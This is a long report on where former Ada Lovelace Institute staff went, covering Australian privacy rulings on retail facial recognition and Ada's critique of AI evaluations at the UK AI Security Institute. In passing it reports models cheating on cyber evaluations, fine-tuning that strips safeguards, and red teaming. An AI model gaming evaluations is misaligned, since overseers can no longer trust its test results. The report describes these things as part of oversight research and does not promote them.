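# Former Ada Lovelace Institute staff in government, regulators and AI companies

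## The Ada Lovelace Institute and where its staff went

The Ada Lovelace Institute (Ada) is a research institute in London that studies how data and artificial intelligence (AI) affect people and society. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust focused mainly on education, welfare and justice, set it up in 2018 and funds it. Several of Ada's staff have since left for government, a regulator or an AI company. Carly Kind, its first director, became Australia's Privacy Commissioner in 2024. Andrew Strait, an associate director, joined the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed in February 2025. Aidan Peppin, who led work on public participation, joined the research lab of Cohere, a company that builds large language models. It is harder to establish whether they took Ada's ideas with them.

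### Founders, money and research

*Our Strategy 2019–2020* lists eight organisations that helped the Nuffield Foundation to found the Ada Lovelace Institute: the Alan Turing Institute (the UK's national institute for data science and AI), the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Royal Statistical Society, the Wellcome Trust, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, the philanthropic organisation Luminate, and the technology trade association techUK. Ada describes itself as independent of government and industry, and its funding fits that description, but its early leadership came from a fairly close-knit group of British institutions. Alan Wilson, the first executive chair, had run the Alan Turing Institute, and the first board included people from the British Academy, the Oxford Internet Institute, the *Financial Times* and West Midlands Police.

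Ada's exact size is hard to state, but it can be estimated. Sekinah reports in *The institute aiming to keep AI and data in check* that the Nuffield Foundation initially committed £5 million over five years. At London salaries, £1 million a year would probably pay for ten to twenty staff. In its first strategy, Ada called itself "a small organisation" and said it would avoid issues that similar bodies already covered. It seems to have grown since. In spring 2025 it advertised Strait's old job, and its *Associate Director, Emerging Technology and Industry Practice* puts four to eight researchers under that post alone.

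Ada's early research programmes covered data regulation, the state's use of algorithms, health data, the carbon footprint of AI, and biometrics, meaning technologies such as facial recognition that identify people by their bodies. The biometrics programme, which was typical of Ada's approach, paired a legal review by the barrister Matthew Ryder with a Citizens' Biometrics Council, in which 60 members of the public were to deliberate on the ethics of the technology. Staff later studied foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and adaptable to many uses, and methods for evaluating them.

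The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Strategy 2025-28* sets out its current agenda. Ada plans to find out what "AI in the public interest" would mean to different communities, gather evidence on AI in public services such as health, education, justice and welfare, and study what gives companies and others a reason to manage AI risks. Its work on risk follows the principle that whoever is best placed to manage a harm, at each point between the developer and the user, should have both the incentive and the power to do so. Ada also credits itself with shaping the governance of biometrics, the design of COVID-19 contact tracing and vaccine passports, and the EU's AI Act.

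### Power, and how Ada expects to change policy

The Ada Lovelace Institute was founded on the view that everyone should get a fair share of the benefits of data and AI, and that both should leave individuals and society better off. Its first strategy sets out four related values. Agency is people's ability to make decisions about their lives and bodies without unwanted interference from technology. Solidarity means that technology should strengthen communities and improve the lives of vulnerable groups. Equity means that the gains should go to everyone and not collect "in the hands of a powerful few". Diversity covers both differences of identity and individuals' say in the institutions that govern them.

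In that strategy, Ada argued that technologies designed without regard to social justice would continue to create imbalances of power and worsen inequality. It also thought power was unbalanced in the debates over how to govern these technologies, and it committed to representing the public in them.

In its second strategy, published in September 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute names "extreme concentration of market power" as one of the main obstacles to its mission. Ada argues that the same few companies hold the data, talent, platforms and hardware, and that they influence regulation and research as well as products. One of its four objectives is to look for ways of redistributing power and opportunity, including "alternative political economies for AI". Ada also objects to describing AI as a race between nations, partly because this has drawn technology companies into "a more entangled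 relationship with governments and the national security state". By then Strait was working for a government institute that had added "Security" to its name that February. He no longer spoke for Ada, so his job didn't contradict its position, but it shows that former staff's careers can take a different direction from the institute's.

Ada's account of how change happens has shifted less. Its first strategy named four sources of change: researchers, who set the agenda for AI; companies, through their business models and partnerships; tech workers and consumers, through collective action and buying choices; and governments, through regulation and incentives. Ada's own part was to build evidence, press for changes in practice and law, and foster public debate. It hoped, among other things, that policymakers would "enforce existing regulation in new ways". An energetic privacy commissioner can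 do that, though nothing suggests that Ada had one of its own staff in mind. The second strategy sorts impact into five areas: law and policy; practice inside regulators, public bodies and companies; awareness of neglected problems; public and political attitudes; and the capability of people and institutions.

Neither strategy mentions staff moving into government or industry, though such moves would fit easily under "practice" or "capability". The first strategy lists evidence of impact that Ada planned to collect, including surveys, download figures, citations in policy documents, interviews and independent evaluations, but not staff moves. The nearest thing to a plan predates both strategies. Reema Patel, then a programme manager at Ada, told Sekinah about fellowships that would second people with a background in ethics to companies and public bodies that use AI. The fellows would apply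 what they had learnt at Ada and, unlike staff who resign, report back to the institute on the structural obstacles they met.

When Kind left, the Nuffield Foundation, which funds the institute, called the appointment "a great accolade for Ada" and took it as a sign of the institute's international reputation. It did not present the move as something Ada had worked towards, and on the available evidence the staff departures look like ordinary career moves.

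### Who moved where

The table covers former Ada employees whose later post appears in an announcement, on an employer's page, or in a research paper. It leaves out board members, visiting fellows and outside co-authors. A dash means no later post was found.

| Name | Role at Ada | Left Ada | New post | Current post, if different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carly Kind | Director | February 2024 | Privacy Commissioner, Australia | – |
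| Andrew Strait | Associate Director, emerging technology and industry practice | Between late 2024 and July 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | – |
| Elliot Jones | Senior Researcher | Date not found | Work with AISI on monitoring AI agents; employer unclear | Possibly the Bank of England |
| Aidan Peppin | Public Participation & Research Lead | Date not found | Policy & Responsible AI Lead, Cohere For AI (now Cohere Labs) | – |
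| Christopher Thomas | Researcher on health data outside clinical settings | Date not found | Senior Policy Advisor, UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), through an exchange scheme | Policy Fellow, London School of Economics (LSE) |

Kind's row is the firmest, although the Nuffield Foundation's announcement wrongly calls the post Australia's first Privacy Commissioner; others had held that title before.

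Strait's dates are inferred from several documents. His staff profile at the Ada Lovelace Institute describes him as in post and features a report of 31 October 2024, which suggests he was still there then. Applications for his old job closed on 28 April 2025, according to a reposted copy of the institute's advert, so he had probably left or given notice by that spring. By July 2025, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique of research into whether AI systems scheme against their users, listed him as an AISI author. He was still at AISI in August 2026, when *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) listed him as an author.

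The Ada Lovelace Institute's profile of Jones gives no leaving date. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), an AISI paper on the software tools that let AI systems act on their own, acknowledges "joint work with Elliot Jones and Andrew Walters (Bank of England)" and then names two other people as AISI staff. The affiliation may apply to Walters alone or to both men. The wording doesn't settle this, but the second reading is more natural, and it would put Jones at the Bank of England by March 2026, working with AISI from outside.

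The Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Aidan Peppin, Public Participation & Research Lead, Ada Lovelace Institute* gives Peppin's role at Ada, which included leading the Citizens' Biometrics Council. The new job title in the table comes from Cohere Labs' podcast *AI & Technical Governance Series*, where Peppin hosts an episode. Neither page has a date.

Thomas has worked at Ada, the Oxford Internet Institute, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (a UK government advisory body) and the Alan Turing Institute, according to his LSE profile, *Chris Thomas*. He advised DSIT while at the Turing. The profile gives no dates for his time at Ada, but his subject there matches a programme in the 2019–20 strategy, so he probably worked there around that time.

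The table omits two people who might have belonged in it. Jenny Brennan, who worked on methods for inspecting algorithms, left in March 2023, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's page on her, which lists no later employer. Connor Dunlop led Ada's European and global governance work from Brussels, and the OECD's page *Connor Dunlop* still lists him in that job. Mirrored copies of social media profiles can suggest where someone went next, but they are too unreliable to support an entry in the table.

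There seems to be no complete public list of Ada's former staff, so it is unclear what share of them the five people in the table represent. The sample is also skewed towards visible jobs. Commissioners appear in press releases and researchers in bylines, but someone who joined a ministry's policy team or left the field may leave no public trace.

### What would count as influence

The strongest evidence that Ada's ideas spread with its staff would be a decision, paper or speech in which a former staff member, or their new employer, gives Ada's research as a reason for doing something. A citation alone is weaker evidence, because a former Ada researcher who cites an Ada report may be citing his own work. Stein thanks Strait, a colleague at AISI, for "extensive advice throughout the project", but that advice may not have drawn on Ada's work.

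The next strongest evidence is a specific Ada recommendation that the former staff member later carried out. Ada must have published the recommendation before the person took the new post, and the person's role in carrying it out must be visible. The recommendation must also be narrow enough that someone with a different background would probably not have arrived at it anyway. A call for a particular legal power or kind of test might be narrow enough, but a call for stronger AI regulation is too broad.

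Shared vocabulary is the weakest evidence of Ada's influence, and the easiest to find. Both of Ada's strategies describe AI as "sociotechnical", meaning that technologies and the social settings in which people use them shape each other. The blurb for an episode of Peppin's podcast at Cohere lists "designing sociotechnical safety evaluations" as a topic. The word's use there cannot be traced to Ada, because universities use it too. One of Peppin's guests in that episode, Bran Knowles, is Professor of Sociotechnical Systems at Lancaster University.

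All these kinds of evidence could have other explanations. One is that people already held their views when they joined Ada, which hired them partly for that reason. Strait had written content moderation policies at Google and then managed internal AI ethics work at DeepMind. Jones had researched online disinformation at the think tank Demos. Peppin had run public participation projects on subjects as far from Ada's as nuclear power. If a view appears in someone's work from before they joined, Ada can at most have refined it.

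The ideas may also have been widely shared. Ada's founding partners, its first board and Thomas's employers overlap a good deal, and anyone who moved among those institutions would have heard similar arguments in several places. If other organisations were making the same recommendation at the same time, a former staff member acting on it is weak evidence of Ada's influence.

The employer may also have already chosen its course. AISI was evaluating AI models well before Strait's name appeared on its papers, and a privacy commissioner in Australia applies an Act that dates from 1988. A change of direction soon after the person arrived would be stronger evidence of influence than a policy that was already under way. If a regulator doesn't mention Ada, that is only weak evidence against influence, because regulators justify findings by statute and precedent and would have no reason to mention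 a foreign research institute even if one had shaped the commissioner's thinking. Employers also often pick people who already agree with them. If a government or a company hired someone because of a name made at Ada, Ada's reputation affected the appointment but not necessarily anything the person did afterwards.

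## Carly Kind as Australia's Privacy Commissioner

The Australian government announced Kind's appointment in November 2023, and she took up the post on 26 February 2024. The Privacy Commissioner works within the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the national regulator for privacy and freedom of information. In *Freedom of Information Commissioner and Privacy Commissioner appointments*, the then Attorney-General, Mark Dreyfus, presented the appointment as the return of a standalone post that the previous government had abolished. Angelene Falk, the Information Commissioner, had been doing the privacy job as well as her own, so Kind was the first separate Privacy Commissioner in years. Dreyfus gave the new Freedom of Information Commissioner a five-year term and didn't state the length of Kind's term, which is probably the same.

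The commissioner enforces the Privacy Act 1988, whose main rules are the Australian Privacy Principles (APPs). She can investigate an organisation on her own initiative and issue a determination, a formal finding on whether it broke the Act. The organisation can then ask the Administrative Review Tribunal to consider the matter afresh.

### Ada's biometrics research

Kind was director when Ada did its main work on biometrics. *Beyond face value* (2019) surveyed about 4,000 UK adults on facial recognition. A majority wanted the government to restrict police use of it, and very few approved of shops using it to track customers. Ada called for everyone selling or using the technology in the UK to join a voluntary moratorium, to allow time for public debate. The Citizens' Biometrics Council, which reported in 2021, wanted broader legislation, an independent oversight body with real authority,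 and minimum standards for how organisations design and use biometric systems.

Matthew Ryder's legal review followed in 2022. Ryder found the law in England and Wales fragmented and unclear, and recommended a new statute covering both public and private uses of biometrics, whether to identify people or to sort them into categories. He also wanted live facial recognition suspended until the new framework was in place. In its accompanying recommendations, Ada asked for similar legislation, an independent regulator to enforce it, and a check that each system was accurate and proportionate before anyone used it.

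Nearly all of this needed a legislature. Kind could decide how Australia's Privacy Act 1988 applied to cameras in shops, but she could not pass a new statute or declare a moratorium. Two cases about such cameras were waiting when she arrived. According to CHOICE's *Kmart's facial recognition technology broke the law, commissioner rules*, the consumer group's own reporting in 2022 prompted the OAIC to investigate the hardware chain Bunnings and the discount retailer Kmart.

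### The consent rule

APP 3.3 forbids an organisation from collecting sensitive information about people unless they consent and the organisation reasonably needs the information for its work, or an exception applies. A facial image counts as sensitive information when a system uses it to identify people automatically, and so does the numerical template the system derives from it. Kind (2025), in *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into Kmart Australia Limited (Privacy)*, explains that valid consent must be informed, voluntary, current and specific. A shop can hardly get such consent from everyone who enters.

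Retailers therefore rely on exceptions called permitted general situations, which Parliament added to the Act in 2012. One covers serious threats to life, health or safety where it is unreasonable or impracticable to get consent. Another covers suspected unlawful activity or serious misconduct connected with the organisation's work. Under either, the organisation must reasonably believe that collecting the information is necessary, which means more than helpful or convenient but less than indispensable. The belief must be sincere, and the facts at the time must have given a reasonable person grounds for it.

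Kind tested the retailers' beliefs by asking whether the system suited the problem, whether the retailer could have used something less intrusive, and whether the benefits justified the loss of privacy.

### Bunnings and Kmart

Bunnings used cameras to capture the face of every person entering its stores, converted each image into a string of numbers, and compared it with a database of people it considered a risk. Staff received an alert if the system found a match. According to OAIC's case summary, *Bunnings determination*, the system ran for three years from November 2018 and covered 63 stores across Victoria and New South Wales. Other accounts give 62, and the difference seems to come from a trial store. Inside Retail's *Tribunal partially overturns ruling on Bunnings privacy breach* describes a trial in one store, followed by an expansion to 62 from January 2019.

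Kind signed her determination on 29 October 2024 and published it on 19 November. She found that Bunnings had collected sensitive information without consent, failed to notify customers properly, left facial recognition out of its privacy policy, and lacked adequate procedures for complying with the Act. The cameras had probably captured hundreds of thousands of people. She ordered Bunnings not to repeat the practice, to publish a statement, and to destroy the data after a year. In OAIC's *Bunnings breached Australians' privacy with facial recognition tool*, Kind accepted that Bunnings meant well and faced real violence, but called facial recognition "the most intrusive option". In *Facial recognition technology in retail settings after the Bunnings decision*, she added that a system built to spot known offenders addressed only a small part of the security threat, and that a face mask could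 defeat it.

Kmart had a weaker reason for scanning its customers. It used facial recognition in 28 stores between June 2020 and July 2022 to catch people returning goods they had never bought. Its cameras took five or six images of each person at the entrance and again at the returns counter. The system compared faces at the counter with the faces of everyone who had entered that store, and with a database, shared between stores, of people Kmart suspected of refund fraud. If a refund request looked suspicious, staff could pull up footage of the customer arriving.

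In the August 2025 determination, Kind accepted that Kmart had reason to suspect fraud and that the manager who sponsored the trial sincerely thought the system was necessary. But she found no evidence that Kmart had considered the system's practical limits, and she judged the system only partly suitable. She compared the value of the refunds it had prevented with the estimated scale of the fraud, and thought this showed how limited the system was. The published version redacts the amounts, so outsiders can't check the comparison.

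Kmart argued that an alternative method should count only if it was equally effective. Kind rejected that test because shops normally combine several kinds of security, and no single measure has to be sufficient on its own. She suggested that Kmart could have moved the returns counter to the entrance, put radio tags on goods, or asked for proof of purchase and photo identification. Kmart had tightened its proof-of-purchase rule for "change of mind" returns in August 2024.

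In a blog post on the case, Kind wrote that scanning everyone was a disproportionate interference with privacy because only a small proportion of the people scanned could have been involved in refund fraud. A Kmart spokesperson quoted in SBS's *Unlawful* called the scanning a limited trial, said that Kmart kept images only if they matched a person of interest, and pointed to an 85 per cent rise in threatening incidents over refunds between August 2024 and March 2025. Those incidents came well after the trial ended, so they can't show what Kmart reasonably believed during the trial.

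### The tribunal's ruling

Bunnings appealed, and on 4 February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal set aside the finding on consent (2026 ARTA 130). The OAIC has since dated the ruling to March, possibly confusing it with Kind's statement on the case, which Digital Policy Alert's *Privacy Commissioner issued statement on administrative tribunal's decision* dates to 5 March.

The tribunal upheld Kind's other findings. It agreed that Bunnings had told customers too little, that its privacy policy was deficient, and that it should have carried out a formal, documented risk assessment from the start. It also rejected the argument that Bunnings had never "collected" the faces of customers who didn't match, even though the system deleted their data after an average of 4.17 milliseconds. Squire Patton Boggs' *Bunnings v OAIC* suggests that this ruling on collection closes a loophole for AI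 developers who process personal data without saving a copy.

The tribunal applied Kind's three questions to the consent issue and reached a different answer. The fullest published account, KWM's *Proceed with caution! Privacy lessons from Bunnings & Privacy Commissioner*, shows that much depended on how the problem was defined. The commissioner's side defined it as all crime in Bunnings stores, including crime by first-time offenders, whom a watchlist can't recognise. The tribunal defined it as repeat offending by known people, which no other security measure could address in the way facial recognition did. It also gave weight to the rapid deletion of data and to the unusual dangers of a Bunnings store, which sells axes, is very large and has several entrances.

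The tribunal was also more lenient about what a company must show. It had to decide only whether Bunnings could reasonably have believed that facial recognition was necessary, not whether it was. Squire Patton Boggs argues that the OAIC had interpreted reasonable belief as requiring something closer to proof. That criticism fits the Kmart determination less well, because Kind accepted there that a company can hold a reasonable belief without proof that its system works.

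Lawyers disagree about which exception applied. *Bunnings "wins" appeal on Facial Recognition Technology* (Klimt, Brown and Suzuki, 2026) describes the exception for serious threats to safety, while KWM emphasises the one for unlawful activity. Bunnings had argued that both applied.

Retailers could reasonably call the ruling a victory. In InDaily's *Bunnings hails landmark victory over use of facial tech* (2026), Bunnings' managing director, Mike Schneider, welcomed the tribunal's recognition of "practical, common-sense steps to keep people safe" but accepted its criticism of the company's signs and privacy policy. Klimt and colleagues concluded that business interests had prevailed over privacy in this case, but warned that other companies might not get the same result. Some critics of facial recognition also thought retailers had gained a great deal. An article published by Monash University,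 for example, was headlined *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all*.

Kind read the tribunal's ruling as confirmation of a "high bar". In OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision*, she said that she had not appealed, and that retailers should treat the ruling as a case study and not a green light. She had some grounds for this, since the tribunal had endorsed her way of analysing the exception and stressed how unusual Bunnings was. But Kind lost on the question that retailers cared about most, whether they could use the technology without consent at all, even though Bunnings had never formally assessed its system's privacy risks.

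In July 2026 the OAIC revised its guidance to match. According to White & Case's *Australia Privacy Update*, the new version allows businesses to use facial recognition if they comply with the Act, and lists five areas they should consider and document first. In the OAIC's announcement, Kind said that Australian law still requires "a precautionary approach".

The tribunal is due to hear Kmart's own challenge in early 2027. Most of its members will have to take the Bunnings ruling into account if they find the facts similar, because the tribunal has designated it a guidance decision. The relaxed test of reasonable belief should help Kmart, but its case looks weaker on the facts. Kmart was mainly fighting fraud, not violence, and it kept the images of everyone who entered for some period, whereas Bunnings deleted unmatched faces almost immediately.

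### Training AI on personal information

Kind has also tried to apply the Act to companies that train AI models on people's data. In October 2024 the OAIC published guidance on this and separate advice for businesses that buy AI products. The main obstacle for developers is APP 6. An organisation that collected information for one purpose generally can't use it for another without consent, unless an exception applies, such as when people would reasonably expect the new use. The OAIC considers training a model to usually be a new use. At about the same time Kind disclosed that her office was considering action against several companies, though InnovationAus' *Australia's privacy tsar sets sights on AI training* reported that the work was still at a "pre-investigation phase".

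The first known result favoured the company. I-MED, a medical imaging firm, had given a provider patient data to train AI. The OAIC made preliminary inquiries and closed them in 2025, satisfied that I-MED had removed identifying details to a recognised standard. *Digital Bytes* (2025), from the law firm JWS, lists some other safeguards: the provider could not publish the data, had to store it securely, and had to tell I-MED if it received personal information by mistake. JWS overstates the outcome by describing it as a ruling that I-MED had not breached the Act. Kind explained in a note to a blog post that the OAIC had neither opened an investigation nor compelled I-MED to produce documents, and that the result was not an endorsement.

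In a speech on 4 May 2026, published by the OAIC, Kind said other investigations into AI training were continuing and would probably lead to determinations or other action "later this year". She expected them to settle what words such as "purpose" and "use" mean when a company trains a model. She also cited a new OAIC survey in which 93 per cent of respondents thought it unfair and unreasonable for organisations to train AI on personal information.

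By 3 December 2026 the OAIC appeared to have issued no such determination. The newest entries in its *Privacy determinations* list, which may be out of date, are from June and don't concern AI training, and the recent announcements in its *Media centre* don't mention one. In related work, the office published *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026) in September, on what organisations must put in their privacy policies when a computer program makes or informs decisions that significantly affect people. In October it also opened an investigation into the maker of an app for smart glasses.

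### Kind's record and Ada's ideas

The most obvious similarity between Kind's work and Ada's is the language of power. One of the OAIC's regulatory priorities is to rebalance "power and information asymmetries", and Ada has argued since its first strategy that technology can worsen imbalances of power. Kind chose "Privacy is Power" as the theme of her first Privacy Awareness Week. In the May 2026 speech she built a third of her argument around "agency", one of the four values in that first strategy. But this language is widely used, and "Privacy is Power" is also the title of a 2020 book by the philosopher Carissa Véliz. The OAIC's *Annual report 2024–25* also credits the regulatory priorities to the three commissioners jointly, not to Kind alone.

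Kind also seems to have formed her views on power before she joined Ada. In an interview with Graham (2024), she traced them to her grandfather, who fought in the French resistance, and to the growth of state surveillance after 9/11. She had worked in the UN human rights system, then run strategic litigation at Privacy International, a campaigning organisation, and then spent almost five years as a consultant. Asked what she had enjoyed in her various jobs, she said that Ada had taught her about leading teams and about justice in the workplace, but she didn't mention its research on biometrics. As a human rights lawyer, she would also have known the proportionality test long before 2019, because courts routinely use it to judge interference with rights.

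The shop cases are also weak evidence of Ada's influence because another commissioner might well have reached the same findings. The OAIC opened both investigations in July 2022, when Kind was still in London, and CHOICE had supplied the facts. The Act already classed biometric information as sensitive and contained the exceptions. Kind's strictness about alternatives, however, was a matter of judgment.

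Ryder's recommendation that the law should cover systems that categorise people is specific enough to trace. Kind made a related point when the government appointed her. In Biometric Update's *Biometric legislation increasingly out of date, says Australia's new privacy commissioner*, she noted that biometric systems increasingly classify people by gender, race or even emotion, and saw "a real mismatch" between the technology and its regulation. She was probably drawing on Ada's work, since she was still its director. But both of her facial recognition determinations concern identification, and she can't extend the law to categorisation herself. The government's latest plans for the Privacy Act include a right to erasure and stronger standards of consent, according to So (2026), in *Federal government presents proposed updates to privacy laws accounting for AI*.

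There is better evidence that Kind herself changed the regulator's direction. She announced that the OAIC would investigate fewer individual complaints and concentrate on broader issues and deterrence (iTnews, *Privacy watchdog to refocus on "systemic harms and market practices"*). Ada's view of technology as a structural problem could explain that choice, but so could a shortage of staff or Kind's earlier career. She told Graham that as a young lawyer she had been frustrated by cases that helped individuals without producing structural change.

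Her determination on 2Apply, an online rental application platform, is probably the clearest example of her own approach. In April 2026 she found that the company behind it, IRE Pty Ltd, had collected more personal information than it reasonably needed and had done so unfairly. Her analysis took into account that tenants competing for a home are in no position to refuse a form. She also objected to the form's design, which used "confirmshaming" (wording that makes people feel guilty for declining) and "biased framing" (playing up the benefits of sharing information and leaving out the drawbacks).

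This is close to Ada's concerns, but Kind took the main concept from elsewhere. In the May speech she credited the UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, with the idea of "online choice architecture", meaning how the way a website presents options shapes what people choose. She may well have come across it while working in London. Her silence about Ada proves little by itself, although she was willing to credit a British source and still didn't name Ada when she discussed imbalances of power in the same speech.

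## Ada researchers at the AI Security Institute, and traffic with UK government

Andrew Strait joined the AI Security Institute (AISI), whose researchers test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as planning a cyberattack or explaining how to make a biological weapon. They also try to get past the safeguards that companies build into their models, and tell the companies what they find. AISI can't order a company to do anything, whereas Kind could order Bunnings to stop scanning its customers' faces. According to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a *New York Times* article reprinted in The Star, AISI has about 100 employees and £360 million in government funding, and has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

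AISI relies on companies for access, and they don't tell it how they train their models. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that AISI also has no basis in legislation. If a company refuses to let AISI see a model before release, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public.

### Strait and Jones

Strait came to Ada from the technology industry. According to his Ada profile, his moderation policies at Google covered subjects such as terrorist content and child safety, and at DeepMind he also oversaw external partnerships. He seems to have left with little faith in how companies manage themselves. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Andrew Strait* records him as strongly disagreeing that organisations were expanding their risk management enough to deal with AI.

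It is less clear which team Strait joined at AISI, but he probably works in or closely with Societal Resilience, which studies what happens when people use advanced AI widely. AISI's website lists Stein's study of AI agents, which Strait advised on, under that heading.

Jones spent the summer of 2022 as a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The Ada Lovelace Institute credits him with leading its work on contact tracing apps, vaccine passports and the recommendation systems of public broadcasters before he turned to foundation models. He was still a senior researcher at Ada on 30 August 2024, when he discussed his latest report on the podcast episode *Elliot Jones on the Importance and Current Limitations of AI Testing* (Frazier, Jones and Patja, 2024).

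Jones may since have become a research scientist at AISI, but no AISI byline or staff page seems to confirm it. There is also joint work that may place him at the Bank of England, and Stein thanks an Elliot Jones, almost certainly the same man, for reviewing the paper. That isn't enough to credit Jones with any of AISI's decisions.

### Ada's case against relying on evaluations

Before Strait left, he and his colleagues argued in print that AISI's main activity, testing models before release, could not show that AI was safe.

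The research behind this was the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024). Jones wrote it with Mahi Hardalupas and William Agnew, and Strait contributed substantially. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 16 people, including four from companies that develop foundation models, four independent evaluators and six academics. They found no agreement on what "evaluation" meant. Some used the word only for tests of a model's outputs, while others included studies of how a product affected its users and society.

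The two most common methods both had serious weaknesses. In benchmarking, evaluators give a model a standard set of questions and compare its score with those of other models. A developer can train the model on the same questions, and small changes in wording can change the result. The choice of benchmark can also be fairly arbitrary. HellaSwag and MMLU spread widely after OpenAI used them for GPT-3, mainly because using the same benchmarks made comparison convenient. In red teaming, people attack a model to find its flaws. This is slow and expensive, it can harm the wellbeing of the people doing it, and a team finds only the problems it thinks to look for.

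Even a good test might reveal little about the product that reaches the public. Fine-tuning (training a finished model further on specialised data) can remove the model's safeguards. A model may also be safe in one setting and dangerous in another, depending on who uses it, what tools it can access and how much people trust it.

Jones and his co-authors still thought evaluations were worth improving. They wanted governments to fund the underlying science, certify independent evaluators, guarantee them access to models, and consider requiring companies to involve the public in designing tests. In the short term, they wanted AISI to develop clearer standards with industry. Later, they wanted the government to set its own red lines, with mandatory consequences for companies that crossed them.

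Some of this has held up. The report warned that developers might game the tests. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities, a problem the report's summary hadn't listed.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's blog post *Safety first?* (17 May 2024) turned the same research into a plan for AISI. Ada's profile of Strait features the post among his work, so he probably helped write it. The authors thanked Jones for his input and drew on conversations with dozens of people who worked on AI evaluations or on safety rules in sectors such as pharmaceuticals.

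Their main complaint was that AISI depended on companies' goodwill. Press reports suggested that three of the four major developers had not given it the early access it had asked for. Even when a company cooperated, AISI could usually only send prompts to the model and read the answers, without seeing the training data. A company could also let AISI test one version and then release another. They compared this arrangement to a drug company setting the standards for its own trials, with no regulator able to refuse approval.

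They made two main recommendations. AISI should work with sector regulators to test products where people use them, perhaps starting with Red Box, an AI tool the government was piloting. Parliament should give AISI and those regulators the power to demand models, training data and documentation, block unsafe releases, and remove unsafe products from the market. Ada warned that established safety regimes typically cost more than £100 million a year, and suggested that a levy on industry might have to cover some of the cost.

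The two publications are in tension. *Under the radar?* ranked mandatory pre-release testing as the least workable of three uses of evaluations at the time, behind gathering evidence for policy and investigating a particular company. So a regulator with the power to block a model in 2024 would have had little reliable evidence on which to base a decision. Ada argued in *Safety first?* that the power had to come first, because companies would develop better tests only if a regulator could act on the results. This seems plausible, since drug regulators gained much of their influence over clinical trials that way, but it means accepting some poorly founded decisions in the early years.

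### Monitoring AI after release

If tests before release can't settle whether an AI system is safe, someone has to monitor it afterwards. *Keeping an eye on AI* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023) made a general case for this and compared AI with other sectors that governments monitor closely. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) set out what a government would need to know. The essay drew partly on Stein's doctoral research at Oxford. Dunlop was on Ada's staff.

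They separated three kinds of information. Integration data shows which companies build products on which models, and in which sectors. Usage data shows what people do with those products, including misuse. Impact data covers accidents, near misses and wider effects, for example on jobs or elections. Companies held much of the integration and usage data but had little reason to share it, and almost nobody was collecting impact data properly.

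Stein and Dunlop wanted governments to set and enforce reporting standards for companies, open up access for outside researchers, fund research, and build their own capacity to handle sensitive data. They pointed out that the UK's Office for National Statistics already receives anonymised payment data from card providers. They also recognised that a government able to scan people's conversations with AI could restrict political freedom. One way to limit this risk would be to monitor only businesses that run autonomous agents or operate in high-risk industries. In October 2024, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop developed the proposal in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* and argued for combining the different kinds of information to trace harm back to its causes.

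Stein then joined AISI, and in March 2026 he published the study that comes closest to putting Ada's ideas into practice. It covers the tools AI agents use to do things such as send an email or make a payment. Many agents connect to these tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Developers publish MCP tools on open websites, so Stein could collect 177,436 of them without asking any company for data.

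He used a language model to sort the tools by whether they let an agent read information, analyse it or change something in the outside world. He then matched the tools to occupations in a US government database, which rates how much people's decisions matter in each job. He counted downloads, which were available for about 42,500 of the tools, as a rough measure of use.

Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of downloads that went to tools for taking action rose from 27 to 65 per cent. Software development accounted for 90 per cent of downloads, so most of this was probably programmers speeding up their own work. Finance was growing fast from a low base. Stein found that the number of MCP servers (the programs that package these tools) able to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. AISI's summary of Stein's paper describes the project as a collaboration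 with the Bank of England, which could use such figures as an early warning of risks to the financial system.

A download doesn't prove that anyone used the tool, and the method misses companies' private tools. Tools that control a whole web browser or computer are becoming more popular, and their descriptions reveal little about what an agent does with them. Stein also expects the method to stop working if agents start building their own tools whenever they need them. That may happen soon, since AI helped to write 62 per cent of new MCP servers in February 2026, up from 6 per cent a year earlier.

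Stein's study collects some of the information he and Dunlop wanted, but without the legal reporting duty they thought necessary. Using public data let AISI start without waiting for Parliament, but it means AISI cannot see most of what companies know about their own users or connect a given tool with any harm it caused.

The study is hard to use as evidence of Ada's influence. Ada published an early version of the idea, and Dunlop helped to develop it, but Stein is the sole author of the AISI paper. Strait's role was advisory. Stein is therefore the clearest link between Ada's publications and AISI's work, but he was an outside co-author at Ada, so he does not count as former staff, and he brought much of the idea to Ada himself.

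### Grants and the Societal Resilience team

AISI also funds research on how society can cope with AI. According to the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*, AISI chose 20 projects and gave each up to £200,000. One, led by Adel Bibi, is developing ways to test and certify agents that operate computers. Another, led by Nick Hawes and the philosopher Ruth Chang, is about AI that helps people make hard personal choices without deciding for them. The round cost at most £4 million, which is small compared with AISI's budget.

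Strait can't have started this programme. The AI Security Institute (AISI) opened applications on 15 October 2024, when he was apparently still at Ada, and announced the winners on 3 April 2025, around the time he was leaving. Stein and Dunlop had already cited the grants in June 2024 as an example of what governments should fund, so Ada was following AISI on this point.

It is less clear when the Societal Resilience team began. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published on 6 May 2025, lists societal resilience among six areas of risk, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control over autonomous systems and others. Applications for Strait's old job at Ada had closed eight days earlier. AISI must have been planning the work for some time before that, and Strait may or may not have been there for the end of the planning.

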